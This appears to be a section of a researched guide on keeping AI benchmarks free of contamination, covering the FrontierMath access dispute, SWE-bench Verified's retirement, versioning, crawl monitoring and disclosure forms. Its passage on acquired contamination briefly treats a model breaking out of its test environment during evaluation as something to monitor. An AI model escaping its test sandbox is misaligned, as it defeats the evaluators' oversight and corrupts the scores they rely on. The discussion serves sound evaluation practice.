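The division works less well for scoring rules. Truong and colleagues would keep them hidden, yet also say that the public design should explain how scores come about. Hiding the rules can help because, in an economic model they cite, developers who don't know how much each measure counts have to spread their effort across all of them. But it is more useful to publish the rules and keep only the questions and answers private, because a reader who doesn't know how a benchmark combines its measures cannot tell what a difference of five points means.

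### The dispute over FrontierMath

FrontierMath shows what can happen when outsiders do not know who has access to a benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, announced this set of several hundred original mathematics problems in November 2024. Many of the problems would take a specialist hours or days. On December 20, OpenAI announced its model o3 and said it had solved about 25% of the problems. The same day, Epoch AI updated its paper to thank OpenAI for supporting the benchmark.

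The LessWrong forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* objected that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's funding. They had signed confidentiality agreements and followed strict rules to avoid leaks, such as not discussing problems by email. According to the post, most people believed that Epoch AI would keep all the questions and answers private and run every test itself.

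Tamay Besiroglu replied on Epoch AI's behalf that the contract had prevented it from disclosing the funder, or OpenAI's access to the data, until around o3's launch. Besiroglu called this a mistake and said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had a large share of the problems and solutions but had agreed verbally not to train on them.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. Epoch AI could test any model on them and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions or answers. Epoch AI also conceded that it had not systematically told contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, although the contract had allowed it to.

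OpenAI's side denied using any FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. Besiroglu said that OpenAI employees had publicly described the benchmark as "strongly held out".

Critics replied that a promise not to train on the problems would still let OpenAI use them for validation. A developer can test many experimental versions of a model on a benchmark and keep the changes that raise the score. *some lessons from the openai frontiermath debacle*, another forum post, raised the possibility that OpenAI had used the problems to check a model that grades reasoning steps. OpenAI's denial would rule this out if accurate, but outsiders could not confirm it. One contributor doubted that even a written promise would help much, because nobody could verify it and developers sometimes train on data without noticing.

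#### The held-out problems

Besiroglu wrote as though the held-out set already existed, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, wrote that the team was still developing it. Glazer believed that OpenAI's score was legitimate but said that Epoch AI could not vouch for it before running its own test. Epoch AI later confirmed that it was still finalizing 50 problems, for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

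The economist Paul Romer objected to that arrangement in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* and wanted a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. A company that has the questions can work out the answers. Epoch AI could have avoided the confusion about whether the set existed by publishing a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that proves the file existed by the date the code was published without revealing its contents.

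For Tier 4, a harder set that OpenAI also funded, Epoch AI keeps some of the questions private too. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the terms of access and one model's scores:

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 290 | 48 |
| Questions OpenAI can see | 290 | 28 |
| Solutions OpenAI can see | 237 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro's score where OpenAI has the solutions | 52% | 25% |
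| GPT-5.4 Pro's score on the held-out problems | 42% | 55% |

Neither gap is statistically significant. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a stranger earlier result, in which GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems OpenAI could see and 10 of the 20 held-out ones. If Epoch AI had drawn the 20 at random, a gap at least this unlikely would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. A leak to OpenAI cannot explain the gap, because the model did better on the problems OpenAI did *not* have. The held-out problems may be easier. If so, a leak could have raised the score on the other 28 without showing up in the comparison, so we can't tell from these results whether there was one.

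Epoch AI tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website after its usual software timed out. The text of the 20 held-out problems therefore passed through OpenAI's servers, though this does not mean that anyone at OpenAI read them or trained on them. Testing a closed model makes it hard to keep the questions from the company that owns it.

### The case for publishing everything

Supporters of full openness would accept more contamination so that anyone can check the tests, and would deal with it by continually adding new items. FrontierMath illustrates several drawbacks of private benchmarks.

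Errors are the most serious concern. In June 2026, about a year and a half after announcing FrontierMath, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 more. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. An AI-assisted review had flagged many of them the month before. By then, people had compared several generations of models on the flawed version.

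Publication might not have exposed these errors quickly, since few people are able and willing to check research-level mathematics for free. Wrong answers can also remain in public benchmarks for years, as they did in MMLU. But outsiders can find and document the errors in MMLU, whereas they could examine only the few FrontierMath problems that Epoch AI had published.

Private items also make scores harder to reproduce. Glazer wrote that OpenAI's o3-mini scored 11% in Epoch AI's own test and that the team did not know what explained higher reported scores. Possible reasons included more computing power, access to tools, and taking a majority vote over many attempts. With public items, other researchers could have tested these explanations. Glazer also doubted whether keeping FrontierMath private was worth the effort.

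Access is unequal too. OpenAI can run its share of FrontierMath as often as it likes, while its competitors depend on Epoch AI. In *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) add that private testing limits how often developers can evaluate their models and imposes costs that disadvantage open-source projects. A graduate student with an idea for a better scoring method may never see the questions.

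Epoch AI chose different terms for a later benchmark, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, which the charity Schmidt Sciences paid for with a grant. Its mathematical problems were all unsolved when it came out, so Epoch AI could publish the questions without risk of leaking the answers. Epoch AI charges for the programs that check solutions, but promises to offer them to everyone on the same terms, with no exclusive access. This approach works only in fields where a program can verify an answer that nobody knows yet, and each problem leaves the benchmark once someone solves it.

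Publishing a random part of an ordinary benchmark and keeping the rest private preserves some of the benefits of openness. Researchers can study the public part freely, and the errors they find there can be used to estimate the error rate in the private part. If readers find mistakes in 40 of 400 public items, the builder should expect about 10 among the 100 private ones and can have those reviewed again. That estimate would be unreliable if the builder had published only the most polished items.

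### Items a model can answer but not learn from

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing questions in a form that a model can process but not train on, to avoid the choice between private and public items. Their proposal uses a feature of the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Each layer of a transformer computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value, which the model uses to process later tokens. Programs normally store these vectors in a *KV cache* so that the model does not have to reprocess the whole text for every new token.

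To write an answer, the model needs only this cache and one further vector, the state of the question's last token just before the final layer. Standard training needs the tokens themselves, because it adjusts the model to reduce

L = −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t and the sum runs over the whole text. L is large when the model gives the actual next token a low probability, so a trainer who does not know the tokens cannot calculate it. The builder would therefore release the cache, the extra vector and the answer in plain text, but not the question.

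A cache made with one model can't be used directly by another. The builder would create the cache with a widely used "anchor" model, and evaluators would translate it for the model they want to test, using a mathematical mapping between the two models' internal vectors. Another option is to describe each item by its similarity to a few hundred public texts, which any model can process. The evidence that such translations work comes mostly from other tasks, such as joining the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another. It does not establish that a model would get the same benchmark score on translated questions as on the originals.

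#### Storage and limits

For Llama 2 7B, the cache file for 500 questions of 200 tokens each takes up 50 gigabytes, compared with less than a megabyte for the plain text. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite research in which keeping 12% of the cache preserved performance and keeping 0.7% had only a subtle effect. Keeping 0.7% would reduce the file to 350 megabytes, which is easy to distribute, but even a subtle effect on accuracy could matter when two models have similar scores.

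Attackers can sometimes reconstruct the text from the cache. Al-Lawati and colleagues report that this is feasible for models that use multi-head attention, an older design, and much harder for those that use the newer grouped-query attention. Llama 2 7B, the model in their storage example, uses multi-head attention. Adding noise to the cache or scrambling it may help prevent reconstruction, though noise could also affect the model's answers.

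An easier attack may be to run the anchor model on the cache with an added instruction to repeat the question. A model that can answer the question from the cache can probably also restate it, at least roughly. A determined developer might not need the text, because it could keep the cached vectors fixed and train the model to produce the published answer after them. Withholding the anchor model's weights would make these attacks harder, but evaluators need those weights to compute the mapping.

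The method also applies only to transformer models, and it is poorly suited to long conversations or tasks in which an agent's actions change what it sees next. An outside evaluator cannot load a cache into a closed model through an ordinary API, so the model's developer would have to run the test. Publication would lose one of its main benefits, because readers could not check the questions for errors.

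The proposal would reliably prevent accidental training, because a file of vectors is useless to a crawler that collects text. A password-protected archive does the same with almost no effort, works with any model, and lets people read the questions.

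## Versioning, monitoring and retiring a benchmark

A benchmark rarely stays as its builders released it. Readers find wrong answers, crawlers copy items, and the software that runs the tests changes. If the maintainer edits the file without recording the change, two people can quote scores for the same benchmark that were measured on different items.

### Records for every version

In *Deprecating Benchmarks*, San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025) recommend putting a version number beside the benchmark's name wherever anyone quotes a score. They suggest using a DOI, the permanent identifier that journals give to articles, as the number. They also recommend that builders plan an archive of the data and code from the start, and name a contact who can answer questions after the benchmark is retired.

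A benchmark's version should cover the test settings as well as the items. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes a comparison of four evaluation libraries that differed in their prompts and how much randomness they allowed. The same model scored between 74% and 80%, depending on the configuration.

The settings matter more when the model works as an agent, because its score then depends on the scaffold, the software that gives it tools and runs its commands. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) examines a benchmark of 500 bug fixes from open-source Python projects. DeepSeek's R1-0528 solved 33% of the tasks with the paper's scaffold, whereas DeepSeek had reported 57.6% with a different one.

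Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page has a good change log. On February 12, 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits, called the new version 2.0.0, and retested key models, whose scores rose significantly. The page's default graph leaves out all results from before this upgrade. By March 6, Epoch AI had made three smaller updates, numbered 2.0.1 to 2.0.3, and noted for each that it did not expect existing scores to change. Readers can therefore compare any two scores whose version starts with 2.

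Evaluators also differ in which items they run. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines, while OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The effect is usually small. Leaving out the 16 tasks would change GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. In the worst case, a model that solved all the other tasks and none of the 16 would gain 3.2 points.

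Epoch AI could check this because the leaderboard's results were available for each task. These *item-level results*, which record how a model did on every item, are probably the most useful thing a maintainer can store. If an item later turns out to have leaked or to have a wrong answer, the maintainer can recalculate old scores without rerunning the models.

Stored answers are useful for other research too. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reused code that five models had written in Epoch AI's runs. It recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review the code. Those three projects account for 95 of the 500 tasks.

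Detailed logs include the text of benchmark items, so they can leak a benchmark as easily as the original file. Epoch AI requires visitors to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated programs, before they can read its logs. For FrontierMath, it shows logs only for ten public questions.

### Searching new crawls

After a benchmark is released, its items are mostly fixed but new crawls keep arriving, so it makes more sense to index the items and scan each new crawl once than to index every crawl. For each item, the maintainer should record the first crawl that contained a copy, along with the matching text.

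The team behind infini-gram mini publishes a table of such searches, the *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*. It gives the percentage of dirty items in successive Common Crawl snapshots. These are some of the results for 2025:

| Benchmark | January | February | March | April | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.0 | 0.8 | 6.9 | 0.7 | 74.2 | 7.3 |
| MGSM | 5.6 | 1.6 | 35.6 | 0.8 | 72.8 | 6.0 |
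| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 13.3 |
| MMLU | 13.5 | 9.0 | 12.1 | 11.5 | 11.7 | 9.2 |
| GPQA | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The share for GSM8K jumped from 0.7% to 74.2% in a month and then fell to 7.3%. The crawler most likely visited a page or repository in May that held most of the benchmark. The share for MGSM rose at the same time, which fits this explanation because MGSM reuses GSM8K problems.

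The fall in June doesn't mean that GSM8K became safer to use, because a developer who trained on the May crawl still has the copies in their training data. Maintainers should therefore count every item that has ever appeared in a crawl, not just those in the latest one. Readers can't do this from the bulletin because it gives only percentages. They can tell that at least 74.2% of the GSM8K questions had appeared by June, but the true share could be higher.

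The bulletin is supposed to be updated regularly as new crawls come out, but in August 2026 its newest column was still the June 2025 crawl. It remains a useful record of how much the rates can vary, but it is not a reliable way to detect a recent leak. A builder who wants monitoring to continue has to budget for it or find an organization that will take it over.

Some of the bulletin's figures also differ from those in the paper by Xu and colleagues, and no change log explains why. For Humanity's Last Exam, the share of dirty items in DCLM-baseline is 0.3% in the bulletin and 0.0% in the paper. This small difference matters because the corpus is older than the benchmark, so a real match would mean that a question, or the text its writer used, was online years before release. The two searches may have used different samples of questions.

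### Benchmarks that renew their items

Some maintainers plan to replace items from the start, instead of waiting for leaks. Their policies differ in what stays the same between versions.

| Benchmark | How it changes | What this makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| LiveBench and LiveCodeBench | New items by date | Comparing scores from different periods |
| ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles | Successive versions, with public and private sets | Following progress from one version to the next |
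| Humanity's Last Exam | Revisions to one set, with some items held out | Comparing scores from before and after a revision |

According to *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, benchmarks such as LiveBench and LiveCodeBench add new items based on models' training dates. An evaluator comparing several models should use only items newer than the latest training cutoff among them, which may leave few items if one model is very recent.

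SWE-rebench does the same for programming tasks. *SWE-rebench February Results* describes an update with GitHub issues filed between January 2 and March 1, 2026. The top six models' scores spanned nearly six percentage points on these tasks, compared with 1.3 points on SWE-bench Verified. The article treats this as a sign that contamination had affected the older scores. But the benchmarks use different tasks, and scores can also bunch together because a test has become too easy for the best models. The update also replaced an 80-step limit with a limit on how much text a model can process, so a model's score could change between updates even if the new tasks were as hard as the old ones.

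A maintainer can write more items than the first release needs and keep the rest private as a reserve. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) presents 100 programming tasks, of which 24 are public and 76 are held out. The held-out tasks could supply three more public sets of the same size.

Replacement items may differ in difficulty from the ones they replace. Pigott selected the 100 tasks for their difficulty against the leading models of late 2026. If a maintainer chose later tasks the same way, against stronger models, each new set would be harder than the last, and a model that had improved could appear not to have.

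### Comparing scores across versions

Even a small change to a benchmark can mislead readers. Suppose a model answers 400 of 500 items correctly, or 80.0%. The maintainer finds that 30 items have leaked and drops them in version 1.1. The model had answered 29 of those correctly, so it now has 371 of 470, or 78.9%. Its score has fallen by more than a point, although neither the model nor its answers have changed.

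Now suppose a newer model takes only version 1.1 and answers 375 of the 470 items correctly, or 79.8%. That looks slightly worse than the older model's published 80.0%, but the older model scored only 78.9% on the same 470 items. If the older model's item-level results are available, the maintainer can correct the comparison in minutes. Otherwise, the maintainer has to run the older model again, which may be impossible if its developer has withdrawn it.

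#### Linking versions through shared items

Comparing models only on shared items works well when two versions of a benchmark are nearly identical. If most items are new, evaluators can instead use the shared ones to estimate how much harder the new version is.

Suppose version 2.0 keeps 100 of the original 500 items and adds 400 new ones. Model A was tested only on version 1.0 and scored 80%, both overall and on the 100 shared items. Model B was tested only on version 2.0 and scored 70% overall but 84% on the shared items, 4 points more than model A. Model B would therefore probably have scored about 84% on version 1.0, so version 2.0 appears to be 14 points harder.

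This estimate fails if some of the shared items have leaked. Suppose that 10 of them leaked after model A's training but before model B's, and that model B answered 5 of them correctly only because it had memorized them.

| | Without the leak | With the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Model B on the 100 shared items | 79 | 84 |
| Model B on the 400 new items | 266 | 266 |
| Model B on version 2.0 | 69% | 70% |
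| Model B's estimated score on version 1.0 | 79% | 84% |
| Estimated extra difficulty of version 2.0 | 10 points | 14 points |

The leak raised model B's score on version 2.0 by only one point, but it raised the estimate for version 1.0 by five. Model B now looks better than model A when it is slightly worse. The error also affects models that never saw the leaked items. If such a model scores 65% on version 2.0, the maintainer will convert this to 79% on the old scale instead of 75%.

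Items shared between versions are especially likely to leak because they have been in use the longest. It is safest to draw them from the held-out set and search for them again before each new version is released. The maintainer can also look for shared items on which new models have improved far more than on the others, and recalculate the link between versions without them. An unusually large improvement does not prove a leak, because models improve more on some kinds of questions than on others.

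#### Linking versions through shared models

If two versions share no items, the maintainer can test the same models on both. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports such results for a benchmark that grades whether AI-written code is good enough for a project to accept.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
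| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |

No single number converts one version's scores to the other's. The drop ranges from 9 to 26 points, and SWE-2 falls from third to last among these six models. Cognition made the tasks larger, drew them from more projects and tightened the grading, and any of these changes could have affected some models more than others. Exposure to the older tasks could also have contributed, but these scores alone cannot show whether it did. It makes sense to treat version 2.0 as a new benchmark.

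Ulurmak and Kurban recommend testing a fixed group of models over time on a locked version of the benchmark. This is the simplest way to separate changes in the models from changes in the test.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI rejected SWE-bench Verified about 18 months after releasing it, although it had become a standard measure of programming ability. The original SWE-bench came out in 2023. Each task gives a model a real GitHub issue and the project's code from before the fix, then runs hidden tests on the model's solution. Some tests failed correct solutions, and some task descriptions were too vague. OpenAI therefore had software developers review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers per task, and kept 500, which it released in August 2024 (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024).

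In June 2025, Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were still faulty. They had reviewed 40 tasks that none of the five leading entries could solve and judged 14 of them invalid. They also rated the contamination risk as high because the projects and fixes were public, half the issues dated from 2020 or earlier, and nobody was adding new ones.

OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 23, 2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and it advised other developers to do the same. It gave two reasons, faulty tests and contamination, which need different evidence and different remedies.

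#### Faulty tests

OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. The audit found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a working solution that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description did not mention. One task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

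The 59.4% covers only tasks that o3 found hard, where faults are more likely, though people sometimes quote it as if it applied to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, and the true share is higher if any of the other 362 tasks are faulty. Even 16.4% is well above Brand and Denain's estimate, which they meant as a strict one. OpenAI used more reviewers, and the two teams may have disagreed about what counts as a fault.

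These faults alone made the benchmark a poor way to compare leading models. If all 82 tasks reject correct solutions, a model that solves every other task scores 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so little room remained to measure real progress.

#### Contamination

OpenAI looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the task's description, its tests and the original human fix, and could change its approach after each reply. Another model judged how much the replies revealed beyond what the questions already contained.

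All three models could recall details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task's description and the exact code change when given only the task's identifier. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. GPT-5.2 received part of one description and produced the fix, including a password check that was not in the part it received.

These examples are strong evidence that the tasks were in the models' training data. But OpenAI did not report how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall, so the audit does not show how much contamination raised the models' scores.

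The contamination bulletin would have given almost no warning, because it lists at most 0.2% of SWE-bench's items as dirty in any corpus and 0.0% in most. The bulletin covers web crawls, but Brand and Denain point out that developers can also train on open datasets of GitHub issues and code changes. A maintainer whose items come from GitHub has to monitor those datasets too.

#### How the two problems interact

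Faulty tests usually lower scores and contamination usually raises them, but a faulty test can also make contamination raise scores more. If a test requires a function name that the task description doesn't mention, a model that has memorized the original fix has a large advantage over one that has only the description.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description did not clearly specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which software version introduced the parameter. This information is in the project's public release notes, so the model could have learned it without training on the benchmark.

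The top score has since risen to 93.9%, according to one of SWE-bench's creators in a Hacker News discussion of OpenAI's announcement, *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. If that score covers all 500 tasks, the model failed about 30 and must have passed at least 51 of the 82 that OpenAI considers faulty. It may have memorized the fixes or inferred the missing requirements from the surrounding code, or some of the tasks may be less faulty than the reviewers thought.

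The same person argued that the benchmark can still measure models that have not reached the top score. This reasonably answers the complaint that the benchmark has become too easy. It doesn't solve the other problems, because weaker models may also have trained on the fixes and face the same faulty tests.

Repairing the tests would have been possible in principle. Contamination was harder to fix. Every task came from a public issue with a public solution, so replacing the exposed tasks would have meant writing a new benchmark.

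Epoch AI took a less drastic approach than OpenAI, keeping SWE-bench Verified on its website with the label "Flawed". This warns readers without hiding past results, but the page still gives Epoch AI's earlier estimate of a 5% to 10% error rate, which needs updating in light of OpenAI's audit.

#### The recommended replacement

OpenAI suggested using SWE-bench Pro instead. Its contamination check had found fewer and milder leaks there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix.

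OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a later audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. The best models' success rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks (27.4%) to be broken, and human engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be. The faults included tests that were too strict, as before, and tests that checked too little and let incomplete solutions pass. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

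OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro because of its faulty tasks, even though the benchmark had done better on contamination. A search for leaked items could not have found these faults. Maintainers should audit a replacement at least as carefully as the original benchmark before recommending it.

### Setting conditions for retirement

A benchmark with no leaks or faults can still become *saturated*, meaning that the best models' scores are too close together for the benchmark to separate them. Ulurmak and Kurban cite *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks were highly saturated. The first version of that study found that hiding the test data gave no protection against saturation. This is not surprising, since models can also reach the top of a private test by getting better at the task.

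San Joaquin and colleagues distinguish full retirement from partial retirement, in which the maintainer fixes or removes some items and releases a new version. They consider partial retirement suitable for many cases of contamination and for benchmarks with a few wrong answers. Full retirement makes more sense if the task no longer matters or the benchmark rests on a mistaken assumption. They deliberately set no numerical thresholds.

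Builders should still choose some thresholds before release, because the decision becomes harder once people have a stake in the scores. San Joaquin and colleagues point out that AI developers have little reason to give up a benchmark on which their models do well, and that benchmark builders may want to protect their earlier work. The builder of a 500-item benchmark could publish conditions like these:

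| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| An item appears online with its answer | Replace it in the next version |
| More than 25 items need replacing | Release a new version within three months |
| More than half of the public items have leaked | Retire the public set and draw a new one from the private items |
| An audit finds that more than 10% of the items are faulty | Stop publishing new scores until the items are fixed |
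| The best models' scores differ by less than the margin of error for a year | Retire the benchmark for comparing leading models |

The exact limits are a matter of judgment and depend on how people use the scores. A benchmark that informs safety decisions needs stricter limits than one that ranks hobby projects.

Some maintainers will no longer be looking after their benchmark by the time it meets one of these conditions. San Joaquin and colleagues therefore propose letting government agencies and industry groups publish their own lists of retired benchmarks, which builders could appeal. Whoever retires a benchmark should announce the decision where the benchmark first appeared, explain how to interpret past scores, and keep an archived copy for researchers. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, also asks for a second score on any cleaner subset. The maintainer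 can calculate that score for every model already tested if the item-level results were stored.

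## Reporting a screen and judging one

Evaluators choosing a benchmark usually have to judge how well it was screened from what its builders published. If the builders wrote only a sentence such as "we checked for overlap with common corpora", evaluators can't tell whether the search took an afternoon or a month.

### What to publish

| What to report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Corpora searched, and how recent their text is | A corpus that stops in 2022 cannot contain a page from 2024 |
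| Date of the search | Auditors can tell which copies appeared later |
| Normalization, n-gram length, scoring rule and threshold | The same questions can produce very different match rates |
| Share of planted copies that the search found | A broken search also returns few matches |
| Drafts searched, flagged and confirmed | These counts show how many flags were false alarms |
| What the builders did about each confirmed match | Matching items that stay in can affect scores |
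| Size and result of the hand check of unflagged items | This is the basis for estimating how many copies the search missed |
| Places nobody searched | Readers may otherwise assume that the search covered them |

Builders should report the counts from before they dropped any items. If they remove every match, the finished benchmark has no known overlap with the corpora, however poor the search was. "We flagged 60 of 500 drafts and confirmed 48" is much more informative, because it shows that the search could find copies and that the item writers relied on public text.

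A reader with little time should start with the planted copies and the hand check. If a report has neither, a low match count could mean that the benchmark is clean or that the screen has a bug, like the one that made the first version of decon miss copies of SQuAD.

Screening reports can also leak questions. Builders can safely print the matching text for questions they dropped. For questions that stay in the public set, the matching text belongs in the same encrypted archive as the questions. For held-out questions, builders should publish only counts.

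### How existing checklists treat screening

*Measuring what Matters* contains a checklist based on an unusually broad review, in which 29 experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. One of its eight recommendations is about contamination and asks builders to do three things:

- Test the benchmark for contamination.
- Keep a held-out set of items.
- Investigate whether common training corpora contain the source materials or similar data.

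The review team also recommends vetting items during construction, especially if the data is already public or a language model wrote the items. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks and 31.2% included model-generated items. The team wants builders to publish the completed checklist as an appendix and explain each entry they skipped, so readers can see the gaps.

However, the checklist sets no minimum standard for any of these steps. QUENCH could have ticked the first and third boxes even though its searches did not support its claim of "zero contamination".

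Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, use grades instead of boxes. Their scheme for medical benchmarks, MedCheck, has 46 criteria. For contamination, the scores are:

| Score | What the builders published |
|---|---|
| 0 | No mention of contamination |
| 1 | A mention of the risk, without concrete steps |
| 2 | A clear description of practical steps to prevent or detect it, such as encryption, a canary string or an n-gram search of open corpora |

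In one assessment of 56 medical benchmarks, 49 (88%) failed to address contamination. A language model proposed the scores and three researchers revised them, using only public papers, code and websites. Builders who screened thoroughly but never wrote about it would therefore get a 0, so the 88% mainly measures what builders disclose.

The scale also treats very different precautions as equal. A canary string alone can earn the same 2 as a search of several corpora.

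There is little evidence so far that benchmarks with high MedCheck scores are better tests. In a comparison of only three benchmarks, those with higher scores agreed more closely with models' results on 100 clinical cases, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.144).

### What must accompany a later score

A screening report describes a benchmark's items as of a particular date. It is not enough to validate a score published later, because the score also depends on the model's training data and on what happened during the test.

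Angulo and colleagues base this argument on acquired contamination, because builders cannot know how future evaluators will run the test. They consider the other four types stable after release, but that holds only if the corpus is fixed. New models may train on newer crawls that contain many more copies of the benchmark, as happened with GSM8K in 2025. A builder's report can therefore go out of date even for models that have no network access during the test.

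Their disclosure form accompanies each published score and has four fields:

| Field | What the person reporting the score provides |
|---|---|
| Strata | Scores for named subgroups, such as rare diseases, with the number of items and a margin of error |
| Elicitation budget | The test software and its version, the computing budget, the number of attempts, and how the attempts were combined into one score |
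| Contamination controls | A status for each of the five types: controlled, not controlled, unknown or not applicable |
| Regeneration | Whether the procedure for generating the items is public, so that others can make new ones |

"Unknown" is a valid answer, but it should come with a reason. The reporter may be unable to verify the answer, may not have checked, or may be withholding confidential information. The reason matters because outsiders usually cannot verify a training cutoff, whereas any evaluator can read the transcripts of its own tests.

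The example record is for a clinical genomics benchmark:

| Type | Status | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Controlled | The scored items are not public with their answers, and the files contain a canary string |
| Derivative | Not controlled | The items come from case reports that are online |
| Temporal | Unknown | Developers report their own training cutoffs |
| Distributional | Not controlled | The benchmark measures this effect by comparing scores with a harder variant |
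| Acquired | Controlled | The network was off and someone reviewed the transcripts |

The form's validation software flags the last entry because nobody monitored whether the model broke out of its test environment. Under the form's rules, the status should be "unknown". The first entry is also too favorable, since neither precaution shows that the questions were absent from the web before release. A screening report would be better evidence.

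The form makes missing answers obvious, but Angulo and colleagues acknowledge that people could still write "controlled" without evidence.

Someone reporting a score on a screened benchmark should link to the screening report for that version, then add what its builders could not know:

- The model version, and its reported training cutoff compared with the dates of the items.
- Any search of newer corpora since the benchmark's release.
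- Whether the model had network access, and what the test environment contained.
- Who or what reviewed the transcripts, and whether anything outside the test environment monitored its boundary.

If the reporter is also the model's developer, it can search the actual training data for the items and publish the result.

### What an audit of 41 documents found

Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders read 12 system cards (developers' reports on their own models), 20 benchmark papers and 9 third-party evaluation reports to find out how much current documents disclose. For the first capability score in each document's main text, the coders judged whether the document fully reported, partly reported or omitted each of eight pieces of information about the score, or whether the question did not apply.

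The agreement figures below come from 29 documents that the coders had not discussed during a pilot. The reporting rates come from the 38 documents left after exclusions, and one of the study's authors settled the coders' disagreements. The rates for acquired contamination use only the 21 documents to which the question applied.

| Information | Coders agreed | κ | Fully reported | At least partly reported |
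|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strata | 45% | 0.18 | 39% | 58% |
| Elicitation budget | 48% | 0.10 | 13% | 92% |
| Direct contamination | 69% | 0.33 | 5% | 21% |
| Derivative contamination | 79% | 0.00 | 0% | 11% |
| Temporal contamination | 83% | 0.31 | 8% | 16% |
| Distributional contamination | 79% | 0.00 | 8% | 11% |
| Acquired contamination | 55% | 0.24 | 5% | 38% |
| Regeneration | 59% | 0.35 | 11% | 50% |

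No document addressed all five types of contamination. No system card mentioned a control for direct contamination of the score in question, though some may have described controls for other scores. Of the benchmark papers, 37% reported such controls at least in part, but only 11% reported them fully.

The κ column adjusts for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

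A κ of 0 means the coders agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The version used here counts near misses as partial agreement. For derivative contamination, the coders agreed on 79% of the documents, but κ is 0. Almost every answer was "omitted", and two people who nearly always give the same answer will often agree by chance. The audit therefore doesn't show whether coders would agree about documents that do discuss source material.

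Combining all eight questions gives a κ of 0.46, which looks better than any single row only because the estimated chance agreement falls from an average of 0.693 to 0.554. Observed agreement, with credit for near misses, is 0.759 either way.

#### What low agreement means for checklists

Many of the coders' disagreements were about how much detail was enough. On elicitation budgets, one coder judged that 11 documents identified their test software, while the other recorded it as missing. All 11 were finally coded as "partly reported". On acquired contamination, the coders still disagreed about when the question applied after both received the same written clarification.

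Disagreements on this scale make the reporting rates uncertain. Depending on how one settles the disputed cases, the share of documents that fully report strata could be between 14% and 51%, and the share that fully report acquired contamination could be between 0% and 45%.

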